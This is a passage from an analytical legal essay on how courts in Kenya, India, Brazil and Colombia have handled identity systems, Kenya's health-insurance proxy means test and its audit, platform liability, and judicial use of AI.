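Ngaah's order cancelled only the announcement of 18 November 2020 on Huduma cards, so it did not cover Maisha Namba, which the government introduced later. Section 31 still applied to the new scheme, but somebody had to go back to court to enforce it.

Mugambi then ruled that Haki na Sheria Initiative could not reopen the question of Maisha Namba's rollout, because Katiba Institute had already litigated it. There are good reasons for this rule, since new organisations could otherwise block a government's project indefinitely by bringing the same case again. The result still favours the government, because it can get a fresh start by replacing its scheme and its opponents cannot get one by finding a new claimant.

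A court could reduce the problem if its order defined the halted system by function. For example, it could forbid the state to issue any national identity credential based on data already collected until the state had published an assessment and the court had considered objections. That order would cover a successor under any name. It would also commit the judges to supervising the identity system for years, as Colombian judges have supervised the health plan.

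### Who pays for a halt

Halting Worldcoin deprived would-be users of a payment of about $50. Stopping a facial recognition system may let some fugitives escape, which is a real harm, though police had other ways of finding people. Halting a national identity system is different because it most hurts people who don't yet have a card. A Kenyan who has just turned 18 needs an identity card to vote, open a bank account or register a phone. If a court stops registration for six months, that person can't do any of these things in that time, while older people who already have cards are unaffected.

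Mugambi faced this problem in July and August 2024. His first order protected people from a harm that might become permanent, and his second from one that was already happening. Both concerns were reasonable, but he had few facts with which to compare them, since the claimants' complaint was that the government had failed to properly produce the document meant to set out the risks.

A partial halt can help. For example, a judge could let officials keep issuing ordinary identity cards but forbid them to link the new number to other databases. The 2019 order on Huduma Namba was a similar compromise that allowed registration but made it voluntary. This kept the service running but also let the government build almost the entire database before the court decided whether the scheme was lawful. By then, undoing the collection would have required a judge to order the state to erase the records of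 nearly 40 million people.

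## Kenya's health insurance algorithm, where both kinds of case meet

Kenya's High Court, which halted Huduma Namba and Worldcoin's iris scans, has been hearing challenges to the country's new public health insurance scheme since 2023. These cases are about access to treatment, like the lawsuits in Colombia and Brazil, and also about software, because a statistical model sets how much most households must pay. Judges have ruled against parts of the scheme several times, but there is no sign that any of them examined how often the model estimates a household's income incorrectly.

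### How the model sets a premium

The Social Health Authority (SHA) took over from the National Hospital Insurance Fund in October 2024. Employers deduct salaried workers' contributions, which are 2.75% of gross pay. But about 83% of Kenyan workers are in the informal economy and have no payslips. They could join the old fund voluntarily for a flat 500 shillings a month. Now they must register and pay 2.75% of their household's income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month, unless the state classes them as too poor to pay.

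SHA doesn't know what these households earn, so it uses a proxy means test, a statistical model that estimates a household's income from visible traits such as its roof, toilet and possessions. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, the developers fitted the model to a 2021 government survey of 17,000 households. The model predicts consumption, the total value of what a household uses, rather than income itself, because surveys measure consumption more reliably.

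The prediction is a weighted sum:

log(c) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

Here c is consumption per person, each x is a fact about the household, and each b is the weight of that fact. The 43 facts include the sex and education of the head of the household, the county, the number of rooms, the materials of the walls and roof, the water source, and whether the family owns a fridge, a radio or a bicycle. Urban and rural households have separate sets of weights. Because the model predicts a logarithm, each fact changes the estimate by a percentage. If owning a radio had a weight of 0.1, it would raise the estimate by about 10%. To set the premium, SHA has to undo the logarithm, convert the result into a household income and take 2.75% of it.

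Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) gives the example of a couple who grow maize in rural Murang'a County and have two children. Owning their home adds 3,287 shillings to their predicted monthly income, a phone adds 2,970 and electricity adds 2,139, while their iron roof subtracts 1,710. The model doesn't account for their bad harvest. It predicts that they earn 18,500 shillings when they earn 11,000, so they would pay about 509 shillings a month instead of 303.

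### Why it overestimates low incomes

Two families can give identical answers even though one has just lost its main earner. The model must give both the same figure, and its overall error is smallest when that figure is roughly the average for families with those answers. That average is too high for the poorer family and too low for the richer one.

The size of this effect depends on R-squared, the share of the variation in consumption that the model explains. When reporters rebuilt the model, they got an R-squared of 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. On the logarithmic scale, the model therefore places a poor rural household, on average, only 46% as far below the mean as it really is. If a rural household lives on half the typical amount, the model will tend to put it at about 73% of the typical amount, an overestimate of nearly half. If it lives on twice the typical amount,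 the model will tend to put it at about 1.4 times the typical amount, an underestimate of roughly 30%. Better data could shrink these errors, but only perfect prediction would eliminate them.

A household that earns 15,000 shillings a month, about €100, should pay about 413 shillings. If the model predicts an income of 30,000, the household pays 825, or 5.5% of its real income. The old flat rate of 500 shillings would have cost it 3.3%. If a trader earns 200,000 shillings and the model predicts 120,000, the trader pays 3,300 shillings, or 1.65% of real income, instead of 5,500. The law sets one rate for everybody, but in this example the poorer household pays more than three times the trader's rate.

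The minimum premium of 300 shillings adds to the problem. It equals 2.75% of an income of about 10,900 shillings, so any unsubsidised household that earns less pays more than the 2.75% rate, even if the model is exactly right.

### The May 2026 audit

Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and the Guardian published their investigation in May 2026, after more than ten months of work. The government had published a formula in its official gazette in March 2024, but the formula referred to household and individual "indicators" without listing them. Africa Uncensored requested the details in August 2025. SHA ignored the request until the Ombudsman ordered it to respond, and in November it disclosed the variables and the type of regression but not the weights.

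The reporters estimated the weights themselves. They obtained the same 2021 survey from the national statistics bureau, fitted the model to 80% of the households, and tested it on the other 20%. They could check its predictions because the survey also recorded what those households consumed.

| Households | Error | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest | Consumption overestimated | 80% (the model got 16% right) |
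| Bottom 25% | Placed above the bottom 25% | More than half |
| Bottom 40% | Placed above the bottom 40% | 39% |
| Wealthiest | Consumption underestimated | More than 60% |

*From Lighthouse Reports. The bottom 40% roughly corresponds to households below the official poverty line.*

The model was more likely to mistake poor households for better-off ones if they had electricity, were made up mostly of women, had a head who had finished secondary school, or were in richer counties. For example, a young farmhand in Meru County lived alone, walked four kilometres to work and reported eating less than she would like. The model estimated her income at nearly twice its real level, partly because she had electricity and had finished secondary school.

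The middle two rows of the table use a measure designed for cash benefits, where a family above the income cutoff gets nothing. SHA's premium rises gradually with predicted income, so a household placed just above the cutoff may pay only a few shillings too much. The size of the overestimates matters more than the number of households whose income is overestimated, but the published figures show it less clearly.

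The reconstruction may also differ from the system SHA runs. SHA could have cleaned the data or adjusted the predictions in ways it didn't disclose. Real applicants, who fill in an online form, may hide possessions to lower their premium, which the survey households had no reason to do. Still, the rebuilt model explained about as much of the variation as one in a working paper by a researcher who had helped develop SHA's system. Its errors are also typical of proxy means tests. A report for the Australian aid agency found that such tests in four countries misclassified between 44% and 71% of poor households as not poor.

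The government had been warned before the launch. SHA had hired IDinsight, an international consultancy, to evaluate the model, and the reporters obtained its September 2024 report. According to The Elephant, which also published the investigation, IDinsight called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey contained too few people from very poor areas and predated several economic shocks. With no newer data available, the consultants proposed sorting households into broad income tiers first and then into narrower bands, and giving people a way to contest the results. They estimated that predictions for low-income households would improve by 7% but did not guarantee that the model would improve overall.

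When the reporters tested the proposed version, it put 47% of low-income households in the correct band, compared with 54% for the original. It isn't clear which version SHA uses. IDinsight delivered the code for the proposed version days before the launch, but a year later SHA described the original to the reporters. IDinsight told the reporters that its job was to recommend ways to reduce the risk to poor households, and that continuously improving the model was outside its contract.

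David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told the reporters that the government knowingly prioritized accuracy for the rich. He reasoned that a rich person who is billed too little will never report the mistake, but a poor person who is billed too much can appeal. This argument is coherent if appeals work, but the disclosed formula implements it poorly, since it still undercharges most of the wealthiest households.

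### The authority's reply

SHA did not answer the reporters' questions before publication, but it later issued a detailed defence, which Bosire reports in *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. SHA argued that the old fund was unfair because some informal workers paid 5% of their income while high earners paid as little as 0.17%. It said 54% of formally employed contributors pay less under the new rate. It added that Colombia and Indonesia also use proxy means tests, and that it had consulted universities, research institutions and development partners about the design.

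SHA also reported that it assesses 45% of informal households at 300 to 500 shillings a month, 47% at 501 to 850, and only 0.4% above 3,500. The state pays for the poorest, others can pay in instalments, and anyone who disagrees with an assessment can ask for a review. SHA acknowledged that no model is flawless and said it was simplifying the appeals process.

The criticism of the old fund is fair, and charging a flat percentage of income is a better principle than charging a flat fee. The premium figures are less reassuring, because they show what households are charged but not what they earn. A premium between 501 and 850 shillings means the model estimated the household's income at roughly 18,000 to 31,000 shillings. If the household actually earns 10,000, SHA's figures count it as a low payer even though it pays between 5% and 8.5% of its income. A model that estimates incomes as closer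 to the middle than they are would also produce few high premiums.

Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living near a Nairobi landfill, was in that range. She registered when she broke her leg and needed an operation. SHA set her premium at 650 shillings a month, but the hospital told her she had to pay for the whole year, 7,800 shillings. Her friends raised less than half of it. She was sent home and had the operation a week later, but has not been able to afford further premiums or aftercare.

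Only about 5 million of the more than 20 million people registered pay regularly. Premiums that are too high probably explain part of this, but many informal workers joined the old fund only when they fell seriously ill, so some would not pay even if their premiums were calculated accurately.

### Aura: struck down, then switched on

Joseph Enock Aura sued in November 2023, a month after Parliament passed the Social Health Insurance Act and companion laws on primary care and digital health. The High Court temporarily blocked all three laws, but the Court of Appeal lifted the block on 19 January 2024. Nation's *More pain as Court of Appeal overturns order* quotes the appeal judges' concern about "the risk and harm to citizens" who were not parties to the case.

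In *Aura v Cabinet Secretary, Ministry of Health & 11 others* (2024), three judges of the High Court of Kenya ruled for Aura on 12 July, mainly because Parliament had not given the public the meaningful say that the constitution requires. The National Assembly had cut the publication period for two of the bills from 14 days to six for one and three for the other. The Senate gave people one clear working day to find, read and comment on the primary care bill and two for the others, and the notices were barely legible.

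The judges did not object to compulsory premiums. They accepted evidence that formal workers had made up 13% of the old fund's contributors and supplied 83% of its money, and concluded that voluntary contributions could not sustain the system. But they held that the law could not require people to be paid-up members to get emergency treatment. They did not rule on the accuracy of the means test, which was not at issue in the case.

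They gave Parliament 120 days to consult the public properly and correct the laws, which would stay suspended in the meantime. If Parliament failed, all three laws would become void on 10 November 2024.

Kenya's Court of Appeal stayed the judgment on 20 September in *Cabinet Secretary, Ministry of Health v Aura & 13 others* (2024). The law firm ALN (2024) explains that the laws had already been in effect for nine months, and that without a stay the country would have returned to the old fund once the 120 days ran out. SHA launched eleven days after the stay.

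The stay also removed Parliament's reason to hurry. More than two years later, there is no sign that the Court of Appeal has decided the appeal, so the laws that three judges found unconstitutional are still in force.

The appeal judges had a real concern about patients, and the court acted on a similar concern in October 2026, when it lifted another High Court order that had blocked a health agreement with the United States since December 2025. allAfrica reported that the judges feared for people who depend on the programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment. But a stay changes the facts that later judges must consider. By early 2025 SHA had registered 18.7 million people, and each new registration made it more disruptive to stop the scheme.

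### Judges waiting for other judges

The next challenge did include the means test, but nobody argued that it overcharged the poor. In *Mweresa & 3 others v Social Health Authority & another* (2025), the petitioners sued in the High Court of Kenya on behalf of people who earn an income. They argued that the rules discriminated against salaried workers, who pay a percentage of gross pay, because a test based on household goods measures only what people have left after meeting other obligations. On this view, the model charged informal workers too little.

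Justice Chacha Mwita struck out the petition on 13 June 2025 without ruling on this argument. Two related cases were pending, the Aura appeal and Petition E513 of 2024, which challenged the regulations that implement the scheme. Courts have good reason not to decide the same question twice, since their rulings might conflict. Mwita said that taking 2.75% of gross income on top of income tax would amount to unlawful double taxation, but he left that question to the judge in E513 as well.

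Mwita quoted a Supreme Court passage stating that the later of two overlapping cases "ought to be stayed", meaning paused until the earlier one ends. He ended this case instead, so the petitioners would have to start again if the other cases left their complaint unresolved.

Senator Okiya Omtatah and two activists, Eliud Matindi and the surgeon Magare Gikenyi, filed Petition E513. Justice Bahati Mwamuye certified the senator's case as urgent on the day of the launch but declined to stop the rollout, according to The Standard's *Court declines petition to stop SHA rollout*. He gave judgment almost 18 months later, in March 2026. Press reports don't give the petition's number, but the petitioners, claims and disputed technology contract all match E513.

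The petitioners won their challenge to the launch. *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules* (Gitonga, 2026) reports that Mwamuye found the government had violated the rights to health and dignity by launching the scheme before the necessary systems were ready. Patients had missed dialysis and cancer treatment as a result. But Mwamuye upheld the regulations and the contract, and refused to shut down the scheme because 18.7 million people had already enrolled, which the stay had made possible.

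Waiting also did not prevent his ruling from being inconsistent with an earlier one. According to Capital FM's *Court rebukes govt over hurried SHIF rollout, demands quarterly progress reports* (2026), he held that the funds established under the Social Health Insurance Act were constitutional and valid. Three judges of the same court had found the whole Act unconstitutional in 2024. They ruled on different grounds, mainly how Parliament passed the law. Only the Court of Appeal can settle what the two rulings mean for the scheme.

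Mwamuye granted a structural remedy. The government had 90 days to file a plan that would guarantee emergency treatment, create a complaints mechanism and introduce "fair and effective" means testing for informal workers. It then had to report to the court every quarter for a year.

This is the closest a Kenyan court has come to regulating the premium model, and it could be valuable. But the reports of the judgment include no finding about the model's error rates and no standard for deciding whether a new test is fair. The ministry could promise better appeals without changing the formula. The audit came out in May, before the 90 days ended, so officials had the evidence to write a more specific plan. The deadline passed in June, and it is unclear whether they filed one.

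Another petition against SHA came before Mwamuye that month. Capital FM's *High Court Transfers SHA Constitutional Petition to Milimani Division* (2026) reported that he transferred it to the High Court's Milimani division in Nairobi because similar questions were already pending there. The court does not appear to have decided that case.

### The means test for university students

Kenyan judges have looked more closely at a means test in education. Until 2023, the government paid 80% of the cost of every student's course. That year it switched to a model that sorted students into four groups by need and determined how much each student received in scholarships and loans.

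Mwita, the High Court judge who later struck out the Mweresa petition, declared this model unconstitutional on 20 December 2024 in *Kenya Human Rights Commission & 3 others v Attorney General* (2024). He found that it had no basis in legislation, conflicted with the Universities Act and had not gone through public participation. He prohibited the government from using it until it met the legal requirements.

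He also criticised what the model measured. It treated private schooling as a sign of wealth, although many parents make great sacrifices to pay the fees. It considered whether a student came from a marginalised area, although some people there are better off than people elsewhere. Nobody had defined "household" income, and students had no identifiable body to appeal to.

These are good questions about any proxy means test, but Mwita answered them without data. Private schooling could be a useful predictor of wealth even if it misclassifies many families. To judge whether its use is fair, a court needs to know how often it misclassifies families, which ones, and whether another measure would do better.

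Part of his reasoning would also rule out an accurate test. He objected that the model sorted students into classes by financial position, whereas the old one had treated them all alike. Taken literally, that objection would bar most targeted help for the poor. SHA's model is less vulnerable to his main objection because a statute and regulations support it, at least while the stay lasts.

### The 2% fee

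In November 2026 the High Court ruled on a much simpler calculation, a fee for using the scheme's information system, and declared it unconstitutional. SHA deducts 2% from each claim it pays to a hospital or clinic, up to 5,000 shillings. Gikenyi challenged the fee in August. Justice Reuben Nyakundi, who made the November ruling, had first refused to halt the fee because the application lacked a sworn statement, allAfrica reported.

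The ground was again public participation. Gitonga reports in *Court declares controversial SHA 2pc health levy unconstitutional* that the judge held that parliamentary scrutiny could not make up for the failure to consult the public about this specific fee. He suspended the declaration for 120 days because the fee supports a system that processes about 26,000 claims a day. The fee lapses if the government doesn't introduce a lawful replacement by about late March 2027.

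Both courts allowed 120 days, but the Aura judges suspended the health laws during that period, which gave the government an urgent reason to seek a stay. The Nyakundi court left the fee in place, so the government can keep collecting it while it corrects the procedure. The government therefore has less need for a stay, but the people who pay the fee get no immediate relief.

Nyakundi also asked how officials had arrived at 2% and whether the fee was meant to be permanent. According to allAfrica, any new fee must come with a regulatory impact statement that explains how it was calculated. No court is known to have required a similar explanation of the premium model, which affects far more people and is much harder to understand.

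### Why the model's errors have not been tested in court

Lack of public participation is an attractive argument for claimants because they can prove it with dates and a newspaper notice, and a win can invalidate an entire law. But the government can then correct the procedure, as it can with a missing impact assessment, and leave every household's premium unchanged.

Claimants also lacked evidence until recently. SHA disclosed the variables only in November 2025, five months after the Mweresa ruling, and the audit came out after Mwamuye's judgment. A household that suspected a mistake could compare its premium with its income, but could not show that thousands of others had the same problem.

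A claimant could now use that evidence to argue that the model makes care unaffordable for poor households, in breach of the right to health, or that it discriminates against particular groups among them. SHA would probably answer that the reporters had tested their own reconstruction of the model. A judge could resolve this by ordering SHA to give the real weights to an independent expert, who could run the same test in a few days. Choosing a remedy would be harder, since every proxy means test makes such errors and the government would still need a way to assess people without payslips.

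A judge could also decide to wait in any new case, as happened with Mweresa, because the Aura appeal is pending and Mwamuye's order on means testing is in place. By December 2026, the household that earns 15,000 shillings a month and pays 825 would have overpaid about 10,700 shillings since the launch, more than two-thirds of a month's income. It might not get the money back even if it won. Nyakundi refused to order refunds of the 2% fee because officials had collected it under published rules that everyone presumed valid at the time, and SHA could make the same argument about its premiums.

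## When courts are asked to write the rules themselves

The AI cases so far each concerned a particular app, database, company or formula. Winning such a case can stop one system but leaves the next ministry free to buy another. Some petitioners therefore ask judges for general rules covering every system of a certain kind. Two Indian lawyers tried this in 2026, and the Supreme Court turned both down. India had looked promising because its Supreme Court has several times written rules on subjects that Parliament had neglected.

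### Vishaka and Delhi's buses

In 1992 several men in Rajasthan gang-raped Bhanwari Devi, who worked for a state women's programme and had tried to prevent a child marriage. India had no statute on sexual harassment at work, so it was unclear what an employer owed a woman in her position. Women's organisations brought a public interest petition, and on 13 August 1997, in *Vishaka v State of Rajasthan*, three judges of the Supreme Court issued guidelines that bound employers across the country.

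The guidelines resembled a short statute. They defined sexual harassment, told employers to prohibit it, and required complaints committees headed by a woman, with women making up at least half the members and an outsider who could resist pressure from management. The judges reasoned that harassment violated women's constitutional rights, including equality and the freedom to work. Since no Indian statute protected those rights in the workplace, they drew on a United Nations convention on discrimination against women that India had ratified. The guidelines would have the force of law until Parliament passed a statute.

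Parliament took almost 16 years to legislate. In 2012 the court found that many states had still not complied properly, and it had to issue further orders. The court had set a standard, but nobody was inspecting workplaces or punishing employers who ignored it.

The court enforced its rules on vehicle fuel in Delhi much more aggressively. In July 1998, in a case the lawyer M. C. Mehta had started in 1985, it ordered the city's entire bus fleet to switch to compressed natural gas by the end of March 2001. An expert authority set up earlier in 1998 under the country's environmental protection law had proposed the measure. The government missed the deadline. A later expert committee argued that the state should set emission limits and let operators choose the fuel, an approach regulators often prefer. The judges rejected this advice in April 2002 and imposed daily fines on diesel buses. The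 conversion was complete by the end of the year.

It seems to have worked, at least for a while. The economists Urvashi Narain and Alan Krupnick, who studied Delhi's air from 1990 to 2005, estimated that converting the buses had reduced particles, carbon monoxide and sulphur dioxide. They found no similar benefit from converting three-wheeled taxis, and warned that the growing number of diesel cars was cancelling out the gains.

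The practice continued after these cases. In 2018 the court laid down a procedure for withdrawing life support, again because there was no statute. Mohanty (2026) reports in *After Harish Rana's 'right to die', SC now hears a case* that the court first allowed a withdrawal in March 2026, for a 32-year-old man who had been comatose for more than 12 years.

### The two refusals of 2026

On 13 August 2026, exactly 29 years after *Vishaka*, three judges heard a petition by Narendra Kumar Goswami, a lawyer who wanted binding rules for the government's use of AI. As The New Indian Express's *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions on framing guidelines on AI ethics* (2026) reports, Goswami asked the court to order the government to appoint an expert committee to write the rules. He also wanted the government to assess every AI system it used in welfare, predictive policing, facial recognition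 and content moderation, have each one independently audited for bias, and publish the results within six weeks.

At the hearing, Goswami pressed only his request for a sworn statement listing the high-risk systems that national ministries and agencies used or planned to use. Mehta reports in *Supreme Court Asks Centre To Consider Plea Flagging 'High-Risk' AI* that the list would have given each system's legal basis, supplier, purpose, use of data, safeguards, complaints procedure and audit status.

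The judges refused this too. "We are not the experts," they told Goswami, and said the issue was highly technical and a matter of policy. They told him to send his petition to the government as a representation, a formal request for officials to act, though he had already sent one in February. The court closed the case without giving an opinion on its merits and asked the authorities to consider his suggestions.

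Two of the same judges, Joymalya Bagchi and V. Mohana, heard the second petition, *Puneet Bhasin v Union of India*, on 30 November. Bhasin, a lawyer, argued that platforms' algorithms steer users' attention, opinions and decisions, and that many users don't realise it. Bhasin wanted the court to recognise "mental sovereignty" as a fundamental right. Roy's *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation* quotes Bagchi as saying that any source of information, "be it an AI or a book", affects how a person thinks. This is a fair objection to the proposed right, because a court would need some way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion.

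The judges called the issue one of "seminal importance" but said it was complex and would need legislation, so the government should consider it first. They told officials to examine the representation Bhasin had sent the government on 18 October and take the necessary steps. The judges saw no need to declare a new right because the 2017 privacy judgment, *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy v Union of India*, already supplied the legal foundations.

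### Do the reasons fit the court's earlier practice?

The judges in the Delhi case presumably knew little about gas engines, but they still acted, relying on an expert authority. Goswami had asked for an expert committee to do the same job, but by the end of the hearing he was asking only for a list, which officials could compile without the judges having to understand how any of the systems worked. The Colombian court that ordered the release of CoronApp's code, by comparison, relied on outside engineers to explain the technical questions.

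The need for legislation does not distinguish the 2026 case from *Vishaka* either. In 2026 the lack of a statute was a reason to leave the matter to the government, but sexual harassment at work also needed legislation, and the court in *Vishaka* acted because there was no statute.

There are better ways to distinguish the cases, though the press reports don't attribute them to the judges. In *Vishaka* the government's lawyer had agreed to the guidelines. The judges could also draw on a ratified treaty, but India has not joined any comparable treaty on AI. An employer could easily set up a complaints committee, whereas a welfare model may need quite different safeguards from a face-matching system. Neither petition seems to have centred on someone harmed by a particular system. These are good reasons for a court not to write a full AI code, but they don't explain the refusal to order a list.

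The court also hasn't applied its reasons consistently. On 4 November the same three judges who had turned Goswami away asked the government and Meta to respond to a petition about children and social media. Choudhury's *Supreme Court seeks response from Centre, Meta to plea against social media* reports that the petitioner wants the government to audit platforms' algorithms, enforce age checks and introduce safeguards against compulsive use. These rules would be about as general and technical as the ones Goswami wanted. But the case may have looked more manageable because the petitioner accuses a named company, cites two existing statutes and argues that Meta already offers such safeguards in Western countries.

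The judges have only asked for responses, so they could still send that petitioner to the government as well. Srivastava's *Delhi HC seeks Centre’s stand on PIL for checks on addictive features* reports that the Delhi High Court has taken the same preliminary step on a petition about personalised feeds, autoplay and infinite scrolling. On the day of the *Bhasin* refusal, Mohanty reported that the Supreme Court was hearing a petition for a national framework to rehabilitate survivors of brain injury, including long-term care at the state's expense. Whether to create such a framework is plainly a policy question, and the framework would probably be expensive.

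The reference to *Puttaswamy* is more useful to future claimants. In that case, which grew out of a challenge to India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, nine judges unanimously held that the right to privacy covers control over personal information and the freedom to make personal choices. Someone who objects to profiling can therefore rely on an established right without having to persuade a court to accept mental sovereignty.

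But *Puttaswamy* doesn't set rules for how a platform may rank posts or how accurate a ministry's software must be. Its proportionality test also gives judges wide discretion to approve a system. In 2018, five judges applied the test to Aadhaar, and a majority upheld most of the scheme but stopped companies from demanding the number under the statute. The ruling is harder to use against platforms because it was mainly about the state, although the court held in 2023 that people can enforce some fundamental rights against private parties. Claimants must also challenge one system at a time, and the Telangana petition shows how long that can take.

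### Brazil's rules for platforms

Brazil's top court, the STF, was much more willing to write general rules. Under Article 19 of the country's 2014 internet law, platforms were normally liable for a user's post only if they had disobeyed a court order to remove it. On 26 June 2025 the STF ruled by eight votes to three that the article was partly unconstitutional because it did too little to protect fundamental rights and democracy.

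The ruling came from two ordinary disputes. A woman had sued Facebook over a fake profile in her name, and a teacher had sued Google over a page that users had created to insult her on Orkut, Google's former social network. The judges used these cases to set different tests for different kinds of content.

| Content | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Defamation and other offences against a person's honour | If it disobeys a court order to remove the post |
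| Other crimes and unlawful acts, and fake accounts | If it fails to act after a complaint |
| Paid advertisements, paid boosts and networks of bots | Presumed liable even without a complaint, unless it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
| Mass circulation of content on a fixed list of serious crimes, such as terrorism, incitement to suicide and sexual crimes against children | If there was a systemic failure to prevent or remove it |

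*Simplified from the rule the STF adopted in June 2025. Email, private messaging and closed online meetings mostly remain under the old rule.*

The third row covers the spread of posts on platforms only where somebody has paid for the reach or used bots to get it. A recommendation algorithm that promotes a post because users are reacting to it doesn't trigger the presumption. The ruling would therefore be of limited help to someone like Abrham Meareg, who blames Facebook's ordinary recommendations for spreading the posts about his father.

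The fourth test is more like regulation than ordinary liability. One illegal post doesn't prove a systemic failure, so a claimant needs evidence of how the platform generally handles such content. The STF required platforms to set up complaint channels, appoint a representative in Brazil and publish annual transparency reports, which may supply some of that evidence. But it didn't create an agency to check the reports, and probably couldn't have. Judges will have to decide in individual lawsuits, after the harm has happened, what counts as a systemic failure.

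The STF said its rules would apply until Congress passed new legislation, and appealed to Congress to do so. A broad bill on platforms had stalled in the lower house in 2023. In August 2025 Congress passed a law to protect children online, which took effect in March 2026 and gave the data protection authority a supervisory role. The immediate cause was public anger over an influencer's video about the sexualisation of children, so the court deserves little of the credit. Congress does not appear to have passed a general law on platform liability since then.

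The United States also reacted, opening a trade investigation into Brazil in July 2025 that covered its treatment of American social media companies, among other subjects. Governments consider risks like this when they decide whether to regulate, but judges deciding what a constitution requires usually don't.

The STF had less freedom to avoid the subject than the Indian court did. It had to settle two real disputes and decide whether a statute was valid. If it had struck down Article 19 without replacing it, lower courts would have had to improvise their own rules. Even so, the new rules go far beyond what it needed to decide the two cases, which concerned a fake profile and an insulting page.

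### Colombia: a health claim and ChatGPT

In Colombia, general guidelines on AI resulted from an ordinary health tutela. A mother had asked a judge to exempt her autistic son from fees for his therapy. In January 2023 an appeal judge in Cartagena, Juan Manuel Padilla, ruled in the boy's favour and included in his judgment several questions he had asked ChatGPT and its answers. One question was whether an autistic child was exempt from the fees.

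In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court found no violation of the right to a fair process, because Padilla had already reached his decision on legal grounds and had not let the software replace his reasoning. But it held that judges who use such tools must say so, check the answers and protect personal data. It also ordered the council that administers the courts to issue guidelines, which the council did in December 2024. The guidelines let judges use AI as an aid but leave them responsible for verifying its output and making the decision.

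The Colombian judges set out principles but left the detailed drafting to an institution that already had authority over the subject. In T-067 the following February, they used the same technique for the whole public sector. This approach largely answers the worry about expertise, since a court doesn't need to know exactly what rules should contain to order a competent body to write them. The Indian judges could have told the technology ministry to publish guidelines by a certain date, but they only asked the authorities to consider the petitioners' suggestions.

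### Judges regulating their own AI

The Indian judges have been much less hesitant about regulating AI in courtrooms. On 3 June 2026, ten weeks before they refused Goswami's petition, they published a draft of 57 regulations covering every court and tribunal in the country. The court's AI committee, headed by a Supreme Court judge, prepared the draft.

In a November 2025 white paper, the Supreme Court had already described invented legal citations as a risk that Indian courts had encountered, according to LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary*. High Courts had also taken different approaches to AI: Kerala's had required district courts to use an AI tool to transcribe witnesses' testimony, while Gujarat's was much more cautious. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) adds that a trial court relied on a fabricated precedent in 2026, and that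 the Supreme Court found six invented judgments in a company law tribunal's order.

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) contains a version of nearly everything Goswami wanted for the rest of the state.

| Subject | Goswami's request for government AI | The draft's rule for AI in courts |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | For all existing systems, published within six weeks | Before approval of any new system; a compliance review of existing ones within a year |
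| Audits | Independent audits for bias | Technical, legal and ethical audits at least once a year, always in-house |
| Inventory | A complete public list | A register in each court, with publication subject to confidentiality and security |
| Human oversight | For all high-risk systems | A human judge decides every case |
| Who writes the rules | An expert committee | A permanent body of judges, an official and outside experts sets the standards |

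*From The New Indian Express and the Supreme Court of India's draft.*

The draft would also prohibit courts outright from using AI to score a defendant's risk of fleeing or reoffending, assess whether a witness is credible, or predict how anyone in a case will behave. Nor could courts use an unexplainable system where it might materially affect somebody's rights or liberty. Anyone harmed by a prohibited use could apply to the court that used the system.

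The draft calls its prohibitions "absolute and non-derogable", but several contain exceptions. For example, courts may train AI on personal data if the responsible authority approves, and an officer may skip checking an AI tool's output if he records his reasons. The draft also presumes in favour of adopting AI, so a court that wants to restrict a tool must justify the restriction in writing. Because auditors may never share code or data with an outside body, the public would have to trust the courts to audit themselves. If a ministry proposed the same rules for its welfare software, any judge who had read about the Buenos Aires cameras would probably have serious objections.

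The public could comment until 15 July. In late November the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) was still describing the regulations as a draft.

In *Supreme Court AI rules*, the physicist and newspaper columnist Nishant Sahdev (2026) thinks the draft exposes a double standard, and asks why human judgment should be guaranteed at a bail hearing but not when software rejects someone's loan or insurance claim. The accusation of hypocrisy is too strong, because judges have administrative authority over courts but not over banks. They also have a special reason to act in the courts first, since they could lose their role in protecting liberty altogether if software made the decisions there. But the draft does weaken the statement that the judges are "not the experts". They made up for their lack of expertise by appointing a committee and inviting comments, and a court can require a government to do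 the same.

### The democratic objection

The strongest argument for the Indian refusals is that voters can't remove judges who write bad rules. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued more generally in a 2006 essay that people disagree in good faith about what rights require, and that a decision by elected representatives treats citizens as equals in a way that a vote among a few judges does not. Rules for AI involve many such disagreements, including over how many applicants a benefits system may wrongly reject to prevent fraud.

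Courts also hear from fewer people than legislatures do. The STF held a public hearing in 2023 before it ruled on platforms, but a court doesn't have to consult everyone its rules will affect. Kenya's High Court struck down three health laws because Parliament had given the public only a few days to comment. A judge who wrote binding AI rules after hearing two or three lawyers would also fall short of that standard for public participation.

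A court-made rule may even delay legislation, because politicians feel less pressure to act once it is in place. This could partly explain why Parliament took so long to legislate after *Vishaka*, although it had not shown much interest in the subject before 1997 either.

The usual reply is that a court also affects the outcome by staying silent. Without a rule on welfare software, officials and their suppliers decide how much error is acceptable, and voters have not approved their choices either. Most people who lose a benefit because of a model don't know the model exists, so they can't press a legislature to regulate it. Waldron's argument also depends on conditions he stated himself, including a legislature in reasonably good working order.

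This reply is weaker where a government has considered the question and decided against a law. In November 2025 India's technology ministry published AI governance guidelines that relied on existing laws and voluntary measures, and it saw no immediate need for a separate AI statute. That was a deliberate choice, whether or not it was wise, and a court that imposed a binding code a year later would have been overruling it. In *Vishaka*, by contrast, the government had no competing policy on workplace harassment and agreed to the court's guidelines.

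Judges can leave more power with elected lawmakers by making their rules temporary, as they did in both *Vishaka* and the Brazilian platform case. Even then, the court's reading of the constitution limits what the legislature can do. Brazil's Congress can replace the STF's tests, but it can't simply restore the old Article 19, because the STF has held that the constitution requires more protection. Restoring it would require a constitutional amendment or a different majority on the court.

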